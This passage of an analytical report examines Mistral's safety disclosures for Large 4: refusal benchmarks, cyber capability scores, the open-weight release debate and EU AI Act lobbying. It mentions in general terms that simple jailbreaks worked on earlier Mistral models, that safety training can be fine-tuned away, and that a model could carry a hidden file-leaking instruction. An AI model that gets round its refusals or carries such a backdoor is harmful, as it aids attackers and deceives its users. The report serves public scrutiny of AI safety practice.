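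- AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in which the model works as an agent, using simulated tools over several steps. Cybercrime is one of its 11 categories. The test also measures whether a model that agrees to a task can complete it.

Mistral's chart gives only each model's average, without the number of prompts or the results for the three tests. If the tests count equally, a model that refused every request in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT but only 89.8% of the AgentHarm tasks would still average 96.6%. A developer building an agent would want the separate AgentHarm result, because an agent that complies carries out the harmful task instead of just explaining it.

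The number of prompts may also be small. JailbreakBench has only ten requests about malware and hacking, so one more refusal there would raise an equally weighted average by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than Large 4's lead over Kimi K3. Mistral's chart supports its statement that Large 4 has the highest refusal rate it measured among open models, but the evidence that Large 4 refuses more than Kimi K3 is weak. The gap with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is far too large to dismiss for this reason.

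### What the average leaves out

An average refusal rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.966^20, or about 50%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may consistently refuse some requests and answer others. But attackers can also reword a request after each refusal and share whatever works.

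In the independent test of May 2026, Mistral's earlier models Small 4 and Medium 3.5 refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but a simple jailbreak still worked on them. Large 4 could have the same weakness and still score 96.6%, unless Mistral's test included jailbreaks. The chart's caption doesn't mention any, and JailbreakBench's list, despite its name, consists of plain requests to which testers can add jailbreaks of their choice.

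Public test prompts also tend to be openly malicious. A request for malware that disables antivirus software has an obvious purpose, but a competent attacker could present the same work as an audit of a client's network. Mistral says the model's guardrails distinguish between defensive and offensive tasks. The refusal test shows that the model detects malicious wording, but not whether it detects malicious intent when a user describes the work as defence.

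Maier also points out that anyone with the weights can fine-tune the safety training away, and that "none of the refusal numbers measures that." Mistral could measure it by training a copy of Large 4 on examples of compliance and rerunning the same prompts. This would show how often the model still refuses after such an attack, and how much training the attack requires.

Such an attack is more expensive on Large 4 than it was on Mistral 7B because Large 4 is larger. The standard version needs eight NVIDIA B300 chips to run, according to KIberblick, and retraining normally takes more. Still, one well-funded group could do the work and share the result with everyone else. Modified copies of open models spread quickly. For example, Unsloth's *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, a harmless version converted for other software, was online on the day of the release.

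Mistral also says Large 4 handles legitimate defensive work "without unnecessary refusals". It cites the model's good scores on cyber benchmarks, which a model that refused constantly could not achieve. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and Mistral could easily have added a refusal rate on JailbreakBench's harmless requests.

### How capable the model is at cyber tasks

Mistral reported these scores alongside the refusal rate:

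| Test | Preview | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 93% | – |
| CyberGym-E2E | 82% | 79% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | – | 51% |

Cybench is a set of 40 exercises from security competitions, so a score of 93% means the preview solved 37 of them. In CyberGym-E2E, the model must find a real flaw in open-source software, reproduce it to prove it exists, and repair it. The flaws are errors in how C and C++ programs handle memory, and attackers can often exploit them. The Cyber Index, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes CyberGym-E2E and measures how well a model can find, reproduce and patch flaws without breaking the software.

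Mistral didn't name the test in its text when it announced the 82%, but its description matches CyberGym-E2E. Stanciuc reports the later score, 79%. Mistral said the three weeks of extra training had brought "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with a slightly lower score. However, LeMagIT reports that Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in the meantime, so the two scores may not be comparable. The extra training could also have made the model refuse a few more of the tasks.

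Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding." Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index doesn't support the claim about cyber. Large 4 scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%, but ahead of Kimi K3 at 41% and GLM-5.3 at 36%. On CyberGym-E2E alone, Large 4 tied with MiMo for the highest score among the open models that Mistral listed.

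Mistral's chart of refusals includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro but neither of the two models ahead of Large 4 on the index. Readers therefore can't compare how often the three strongest open models on the index refuse malicious requests.

Mistral acknowledged in the preview post that two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score near zero on the vulnerability test because they refuse to do it. Maier concludes that the preview's first place partly reflects the other companies' refusal policies. A buyer who needs the work done may not care why those models scored low, but the ranking doesn't show that Large 4 is better at security than they would be if they attempted the test.

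Mistral presents all these scores as reasons to use the model. They also measure a dangerous capability, because attackers too have to find flaws and prove that they can trigger them. In this sense, Mistral published more about the cyber risk of Large 4 than the refusal rate alone. But it did not interpret the scores in terms of risk by explaining how much the model would help an attacker or what score would be too high for an open release.

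### Defenders and attackers get the same weights

Mistral justifies releasing such a model by arguing that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before repairing it, and that the safety filters of closed models can block that step. It adds that attackers are increasingly jailbreaking closed models, so defenders who obey the rules may end up with worse tools than criminals. A company could also lose access to a hosted model in the middle of an attack.

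Hugging Face's staff ran into such refusals when they responded to the breach of their servers in July 2026. Stanciuc reports that some of Mistral's customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents look for ways into the customer's own applications and report what they find.

The objection is that an attacker can download the same file. A bank's security team and a criminal group both benefit from a model that reproduces vulnerabilities, and after the release Mistral can't tell which of them is using it. The licence doesn't help much either. According to KIberblick, it lets people use, change and redistribute the model, except that businesses selling access to the model as a service need a separate agreement. Mistral could require safeguards in that agreement, but someone who runs the model privately to attack others doesn't have to sign one.

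Mistral's argument is therefore a stronger case for giving defenders access than for giving everyone access. During the preview, vetted partners and state authorities used a less restricted version while the public had a moderated one, and Mistral could have continued that arrangement indefinitely. But vetting would leave out small organisations that Mistral doesn't know. Customers would also still depend on Mistral for access unless it gave them the weights, and each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

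The better defence of the release is that it may have added little danger, because attackers could already download DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model that scores higher on the Cyber Index. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable for a model in third place, but it would be more convincing if Mistral had published a comparison of what attackers could do with and without Large 4. It would also be weaker if Mistral achieved its stated aim of building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly.

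### Large 4 against the seven-item checklist

The table is based on Mistral's two launch posts, its developer documentation and press descriptions of the Hugging Face card. "None found" means the item is not in those sources, though it could be elsewhere, including in the full text of the card.

| Item | What is public about Large 4 |
|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Uses such as coding, cyber defence, finance and law; a warning that it could make attacks easier |
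| Guardrails | Built-in guardrails against malicious cyber requests, with little detail |
| Measured risk evaluation | Refusal rate and capability scores for cybersecurity |
| Outside testing | Capability tests by Artificial Analysis; red-teaming by outsiders, but no findings found |
| Evidence that mitigations work | Refusal rates for the preview and released model; no test of retrained weights found |
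| Rule for deciding release | None found |
| Training data | Text in more than 160 languages; no public summary found |

The safety information for Large 4 is a clear improvement on the model cards for Large 3 and Small 4. Most of the new information is in the launch posts, so a developer who goes straight to the download could miss it. On the day of the preview, Mistral listed the model's size, price and features in its developer documentation, but nothing about safety.

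According to KIberblick, the Hugging Face card covers the model's inputs, context length, languages and tool use. Maier adds that in the card Mistral frankly ranks the model as the best open-weight model from the West but behind the leading Chinese ones. This is useful information about capability, which Mistral has usually provided.

By 30 October, the day after the release, Mistral had not yet published a detailed technical report, and it is unclear whether it has done so since. In the preview post, Mistral promised further details on the architecture, benchmarks and later stages of training. It did not list safety tests among these details, although a description of the later training could explain how Mistral taught the model to refuse.

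It is also unclear whether Mistral has added Large 4 to its AI governance hub. The company published an entry for Large 3 with a legal classification, and a similar entry for Large 4 would show whether it accepts that the model belongs in the EU's systemic-risk class.

### Risks without a published result

The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that developers must assess for every model in the systemic-risk class:

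- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- offensive cyber operations
- harmful manipulation of people

Mistral has published results on the third. Its launch posts and the press coverage of the release contain no results on the other three.

Biological misuse is a notable gap in the safety information. Mistral says it worked with companies in pharmaceuticals and science, among other industries, while training Large 4, which suggests it wanted the model to be useful in those fields. Neither that work nor the model's cyber scores show whether it would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. A developer can test for this by having experts compare what people manage to plan with the model and with ordinary internet searches, then publish the overall finding without the dangerous details.

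Mistral also published no refusal rate for more ordinary harms, such as fraud, harassment, self-harm or the sexual exploitation of children. It had suitable prompts for some of these, since JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT cover fraud, harassment and violence, but it reported only the cyber-related part of each test. Running the remaining prompts would have taken little work, because the two tests together have 413 harmful requests.

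## Why did Mistral begin with so little documentation, and why did it add more?

Mistral's leaders argued in 2023 that application makers should be responsible for safety, so that year's thin safety documentation was partly deliberate. The company doesn't appear to have explained in general why it later published more. Its remarks about particular products, together with the dates, suggest that it made the 2023 additions in response to criticism, the moderation tools in response to customers, and the training-data summaries in response to EU law. They also suggest that cyber capability and Chinese competition both led it to publish a refusal rate with Large 4.

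### Mistral's case for open release

In its launch-day statement, Mistral AI called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias" in AI. It argued that developers who have a model's weights can decide for themselves what the model may say, whereas the provider of a closed model decides for all its customers, which Mistral called a "cultural liability". Mistral also expected open models to reduce misuse, because public institutions and companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation.

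These reasons for leaving refusals out of a model don't justify leaving out a description of how it behaves without them. Auditors would have found that description useful.

The statement doesn't mention the magnet link or explain why Mistral chose one. In it, Mistral says it assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and designed its data pipeline in just three months, which might excuse the thin documentation. But Mistral found time to re-run the capability tests on Meta's models, and Röttger needed only about a day to show what the released model would answer.

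### Should the duty fall on models or applications?

In October 2023 Arthur Mensch compared models to programming languages, and a month later he used the comparison against the EU's draft AI Act. In a statement that Willison quotes, he wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." Mensch said that governments ban malware but don't regulate the C language just because people can write malware in it.

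The comparison with C has a weak point, because someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a language model may supply that knowledge. Mensch called language models a "higher level of abstraction" than C, meaning that they let people program with less technical detail, which is what worries his critics.

Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, from November 2023, disputed the idea that a model is only a component, noting that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the model a product in its own right. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) added that security weaknesses in a model spread to the applications other companies build on it. A developer that fixes a fault before release can spare those companies the work.

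According to TubeGraph's machine-made summary of a podcast interview, Mensch wanted regulators to hold application makers to account. He expected application makers to then make demands of their suppliers, creating "second order pressure" on model developers. For this to work, buyers have to be able to compare models on safety before they choose one, and they couldn't do that from Mistral's card for Small 4.

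### The 2023 lobbying campaign

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put obligations on developers of foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, reports that Mistral responded by meeting Roberto Viola, the head of the European Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. The group also reports that Mistral was a guest at a dinner with the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

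Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, led the campaign. Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe. In 2022, while still in government, O had said "we need more regulation," but he later helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, arguing that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

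By October, O was warning that the Act "could kill Mistral", depending on its final form, as VentureBeat reported. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from the Act.

The negotiators reached a deal in December. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that they deleted most of the binding obligations in Parliament's proposal and kept a set of transparency rules. Models above a computing threshold would face heavier duties, but only GPT-4 met it at the time. Open-source models got broad exemptions. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Bertuzzi (2025) reports that in March 2025 he still considered it premature but called it "in a workable state" and named Europe's fragmented market as a major challenge.

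Corporate Europe Observatory believes that lobbying by Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha was decisive. This is hard to verify because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were lobbying too, and Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings of its own with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft during the campaign. The negotiations were in tension with Mistral's case for European independence, but they don't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying.

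The final EU AI Act requires risk evaluations only for models with systemic risk. This limit shaped Mistral's later documentation, however much or little Mistral had influenced the Act.

### The magnet link as publicity

Several commentators thought in December 2023 that posting a bare link was also good advertising, and the reaction to Mixtral 8x7B supports them. VentureBeat reported on the day Mistral posted the link that Eric Jang, a vice president at the robotics company 1X, had called Mistral's brand "already becoming one of my favorites in the AI space".

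There is less evidence that the stunt brought in money. Mistral announced a $415 million funding round three days after posting the link, but VentureBeat was already reporting the round and its $2 billion valuation on the day of the link, so investors must have agreed to the terms before they saw the reaction. The popularity of Mistral 7B may have helped Mistral raise the money.

Mistral hasn't said that it used magnet links for publicity, but the motive is plausible because the company wanted engineers as customers and many engineers dislike polished launches. Seeking publicity this way is also compatible with Mistral's stated beliefs about openness. Neither motive required Mistral to say nothing about safety, since a few sentences in the launch post would not have undermined either.

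### Why critics wanted testing first

404 Media used the word "undeletable" in its headline about Mistral 7B, and the permanence of a release is the objection that Mistral's philosophy answers worst. Even if Mensch is right that application makers should be responsible for safety, neither they nor the model's developer can withdraw published weights after discovering a serious fault. Mistral argues that openness allows audits, but an audit that begins on release day finds faults only after people have copies.

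Mistral 7B probably added little danger, as Mistral could argue, but the company could have known that in advance only by testing the model. The argument also gets weaker as the models improve.

### Five possible reasons for the later additions

Each possible reason for publishing more would leave a different pattern in the dates and contents of the documents.

| Possible reason | When additions should appear | What they should contain |
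|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Within days or weeks of a complaint | An answer to that complaint |
| Regulated customers | As banks, hospitals and public bodies sign contracts | Controls, contract terms and test results for compliance staff |
| Legal duty | Around August 2025 and August 2026 | Training-data summaries and official forms |
| Cyber capability | With the first model that can do serious security work | Misuse tests, outside red-teaming and a rule for stopping a release |
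| Chinese competition | From early 2025, after DeepSeek-R1 | Comparisons with Chinese models and evidence of where the model came from |

More than one of these explanations can be true, and timing alone is weak evidence for any of them. For example, Shieldstral came out two days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but the AI Act doesn't require anyone to publish a moderation classifier.

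### Public criticism

Criticism explains the first additions well. Mistral added its note about missing moderation after Röttger had posted the model's answers, and a system prompt and a paper with a refusal test followed within two weeks of the release. Mistral did not say that Röttger was the reason, and it did not immediately answer 404 Media's request for comment. It may already have planned the paper's guardrails section, but the late note is hard to explain except as a response to criticism.

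Later criticism had less visible effect than it had in 2023. In May 2025 Euronews (2025) covered an outside report in which Pixtral Large, a Mistral model that accepts images, gave advice on grooming a child. A Mistral spokesperson said that the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety", that it was working with Thorn on red-teaming, and that it would examine the report in detail. The Magistral report a month later included no child-safety results, and neither did the later cards for Large 3 and Small 4.

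According to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), the companies had already agreed to report regularly, so Mistral's report to Thorn for the year to April 2025 wasn't a response to the Pixtral story.

Mistral's low scores from the transparency index in December 2025 and the Future of Life Institute in 2026 don't seem to have led it to add corresponding documentation either. Mistral published a refusal rate four months after the institute's ranking, but apparently not the safety framework that the institute had found missing.

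### Regulated customers

Mistral has linked its moderation tools to its customers. When it launched its first moderation service in November 2024, it wrote that it was "working with our customers to build and share scalable, lightweight and customizable moderation tooling". It said it wanted users to be able to adapt the service to their own safety standards. In August 2026 it gave a similar reason for Shieldstral, saying that different products need different policies.

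The Shieldstral post also advertises Forge, Mistral's platform for customers to train their own models, by explaining that the team built the classifier with it. Mistral also presented the release as part of its role as an inaugural member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes as a movement to develop and share open tools for safeguarding software and agents. The alliance had launched only the month before, so it gave Mistral an occasion to publish, but Mistral probably began training the classifier on its 54 million samples before the launch.

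Customer demand explains the tools better than it explains the model reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Mistral had the Belgian bank Belfius as a client by January 2025. Yet Mistral published no harm tests with Magistral that June or with Large 3 that December.

One possible explanation is that large customers receive test results privately. Another is that they ask for something else. Pierre Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. Mistral AI's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, which describes the company to potential customers, likewise promises "deep control, ownership, and production reliability". Customers who mainly fear losing access to a model will ask for its weights before they ask for its refusal rate.

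This evidence comes from the seller. Stock was promoting a model whose chief advantage is that nobody can switch it off, and a bank's risk officers might have ranked their own concerns differently.

### Legal duty

A legal requirement best explains why Mistral published the training-data summaries. They follow the Commission's template, Mistral updated one two days before enforcement began, and they contain information that the company had for years declined to give voluntarily.

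The law may have delayed safety information in one case. Mistral told Thorn that the child-safety section of its model cards had to wait for the Act's final details, one of the few times Mistral has explained the timing of its safety documentation.

If Large 4 has systemic risk, the Act might also be the reason for some of the model's testing, including Mistral's cyber test. But Mistral could have sent the results to the AI Office without publishing them, so the Act doesn't explain why it put the cyber test result in a launch post.

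### Cyber capability and Chinese competition

That result covers cyber requests because of the model's cyber capability. Mistral published refusal results only for malicious cyber requests, and did so with the first model it promoted as one of the world's strongest for security work. It had also added a ban on creating malware to its usage policy by June 2026, four months earlier. In the post announcing the weights, Mistral wrote that "safety has improved alongside capability", though it didn't say that one had led to the other.

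The preview period, which included outside red-teaming, also fits this reason, but only in part. Franzen reports that Mistral planned to use the time to improve the model as well, so it also had a commercial reason to hold back the weights. Mistral planned to release the weights on 27 October and released them on the 29th. It is unclear whether the testing contributed to the two-day delay.

Competition explains Mistral's decision to publish a chart ranking Large 4 first among open models better than concern about attacks does. If that concern had been the only motive, Mistral would also have had good reason to publish a rule for stopping the release and a test of the model after someone had retrained it to comply with harmful requests. Its launch posts include neither.

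Three of the four rivals in the chart are Chinese, including the one with the lowest score. Around the same time, Stock questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models, telling Nolan that they might become subject to export controls and that a developer could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets. Mistral claimed in the launch post that its own model, Large 4, has a "clear lineage from inception to release".

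Competition with China doesn't explain the timing, however. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, and Mistral compared Magistral with it five months later on maths, science and programming, but not on safety. The refusal chart came 16 months after that, in October 2026. The most obvious change by then was that Mistral had a model with strong cyber skills to sell. Mistral probably measured these refusals because of the model's skills, and advertised them because of competition.

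Mistral also marketed itself as trustworthy before Chinese models became its main rivals. In October 2023 Mensch told Sifted that many European customers "won't be willing to rely on American providers". In his foreword to a Mistral policy paper, he again warns of Europe's dependence on foreign technology, listing surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms among the dangers. He argues that customers should trust Mistral because it is European and lets them control the model, and he does not base this argument on test results.

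The refusal chart doesn't address Stock's worry about leaked secrets either. A model can refuse every request for malware and still contain a hidden instruction to send files to its maker. To show that Large 4 is safer in this respect, Mistral would need to publish tests for hidden behaviour and a record of what went into its training. No public summary of the model's training data had turned up by early December 2026, so outsiders can't easily check its lineage.

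The card for Mistral's next model with modest cyber skills would help show which of the two reasons is more likely. If it includes a refusal rate for fraud or self-harm, that would suggest Mistral now tests models routinely. If it has no safety figures at all, the Large 4 chart will look more like a response to one capability and one market.

### What safety hiring adds

Mistral has recruited people for safety work. In an undated profile on a recruitment site, the company introduces Marie, its head of applied science, who also leads its Safety AI team. An undated advertisement, *AI Scientist, Safety*, lists the duties as attacking the company's models to find weaknesses, assessing potential harms, investigating misuse and carrying out safety training. In a copy of another advertisement, for a lead scientist, Mistral describes expertise in ethics, policy or governance as ideal.

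The tasks in the scientist's advertisement would produce several of the measurements missing from Mistral's model cards, so Mistral may have more safety results than it publishes. Its report to Thorn about regular red-teaming also suggests this. But the advertisements don't show whether hiring came before or after any particular addition to the documentation. Safety jobs also aren't always about preventing harm. Mistral AI's *Model Behavior Architect, Safety* describes a role on the Safety team meant to make models meet high standards of "performance, reliability, and real-world utility", and its list of duties doesn't mention dangerous requests.

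Giada Pistilli co-wrote the Shieldstral paper. An earlier profile, Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*, describes her as a philosopher and a senior ethicist at Hugging Face, where she worked on the ethical and legal issues raised by shared models and datasets. Her part in the paper shows that Mistral involved an ethicist in designing a safety tool, but it reveals little about why the company decided to build one or whether she influenced its model cards.

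Staff growth can't explain the overall pattern. Franzen reports that Mistral's science team grew from three researchers to about 300. If Mistral had published little on safety only because it was small, its safety documentation should have grown along with its capability documentation. Instead, the long and detailed Magistral report contains less about harmful requests than the short Mistral 7B paper.

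### Why some information shrank

Mistral says it is silent about its training data partly to protect its intellectual property. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mensch argued similarly that the AI Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, because this would harm the company's know-how and competitiveness.

Releasing a model's weights may make it more valuable to keep the training data secret, because competitors can copy the architecture from the downloaded files but not the way the developer chose and cleaned the text. In the 2023 launch statement, Mistral described its data pipeline as "most sophisticated" without explaining how it worked. Secrecy also makes it harder for publishers to find out whether Mistral used their work, though the company hasn't given that as a reason.

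With closed models such as Mistral Medium 3, the public also lost the details that anyone could once work out from a torrent, because Mistral does not give the public the weights or source code. It had planned for closed models from the start, promising in the same launch statement to develop a commercial line alongside its open models and to give business customers the weights and source code.

Neither reason explains why the model cards for Large 3 and Small 4 omit the warning that the model has no moderation mechanisms. The warning contains no information about training data, and both models have open weights. Mistral doesn't appear to have explained the omission.
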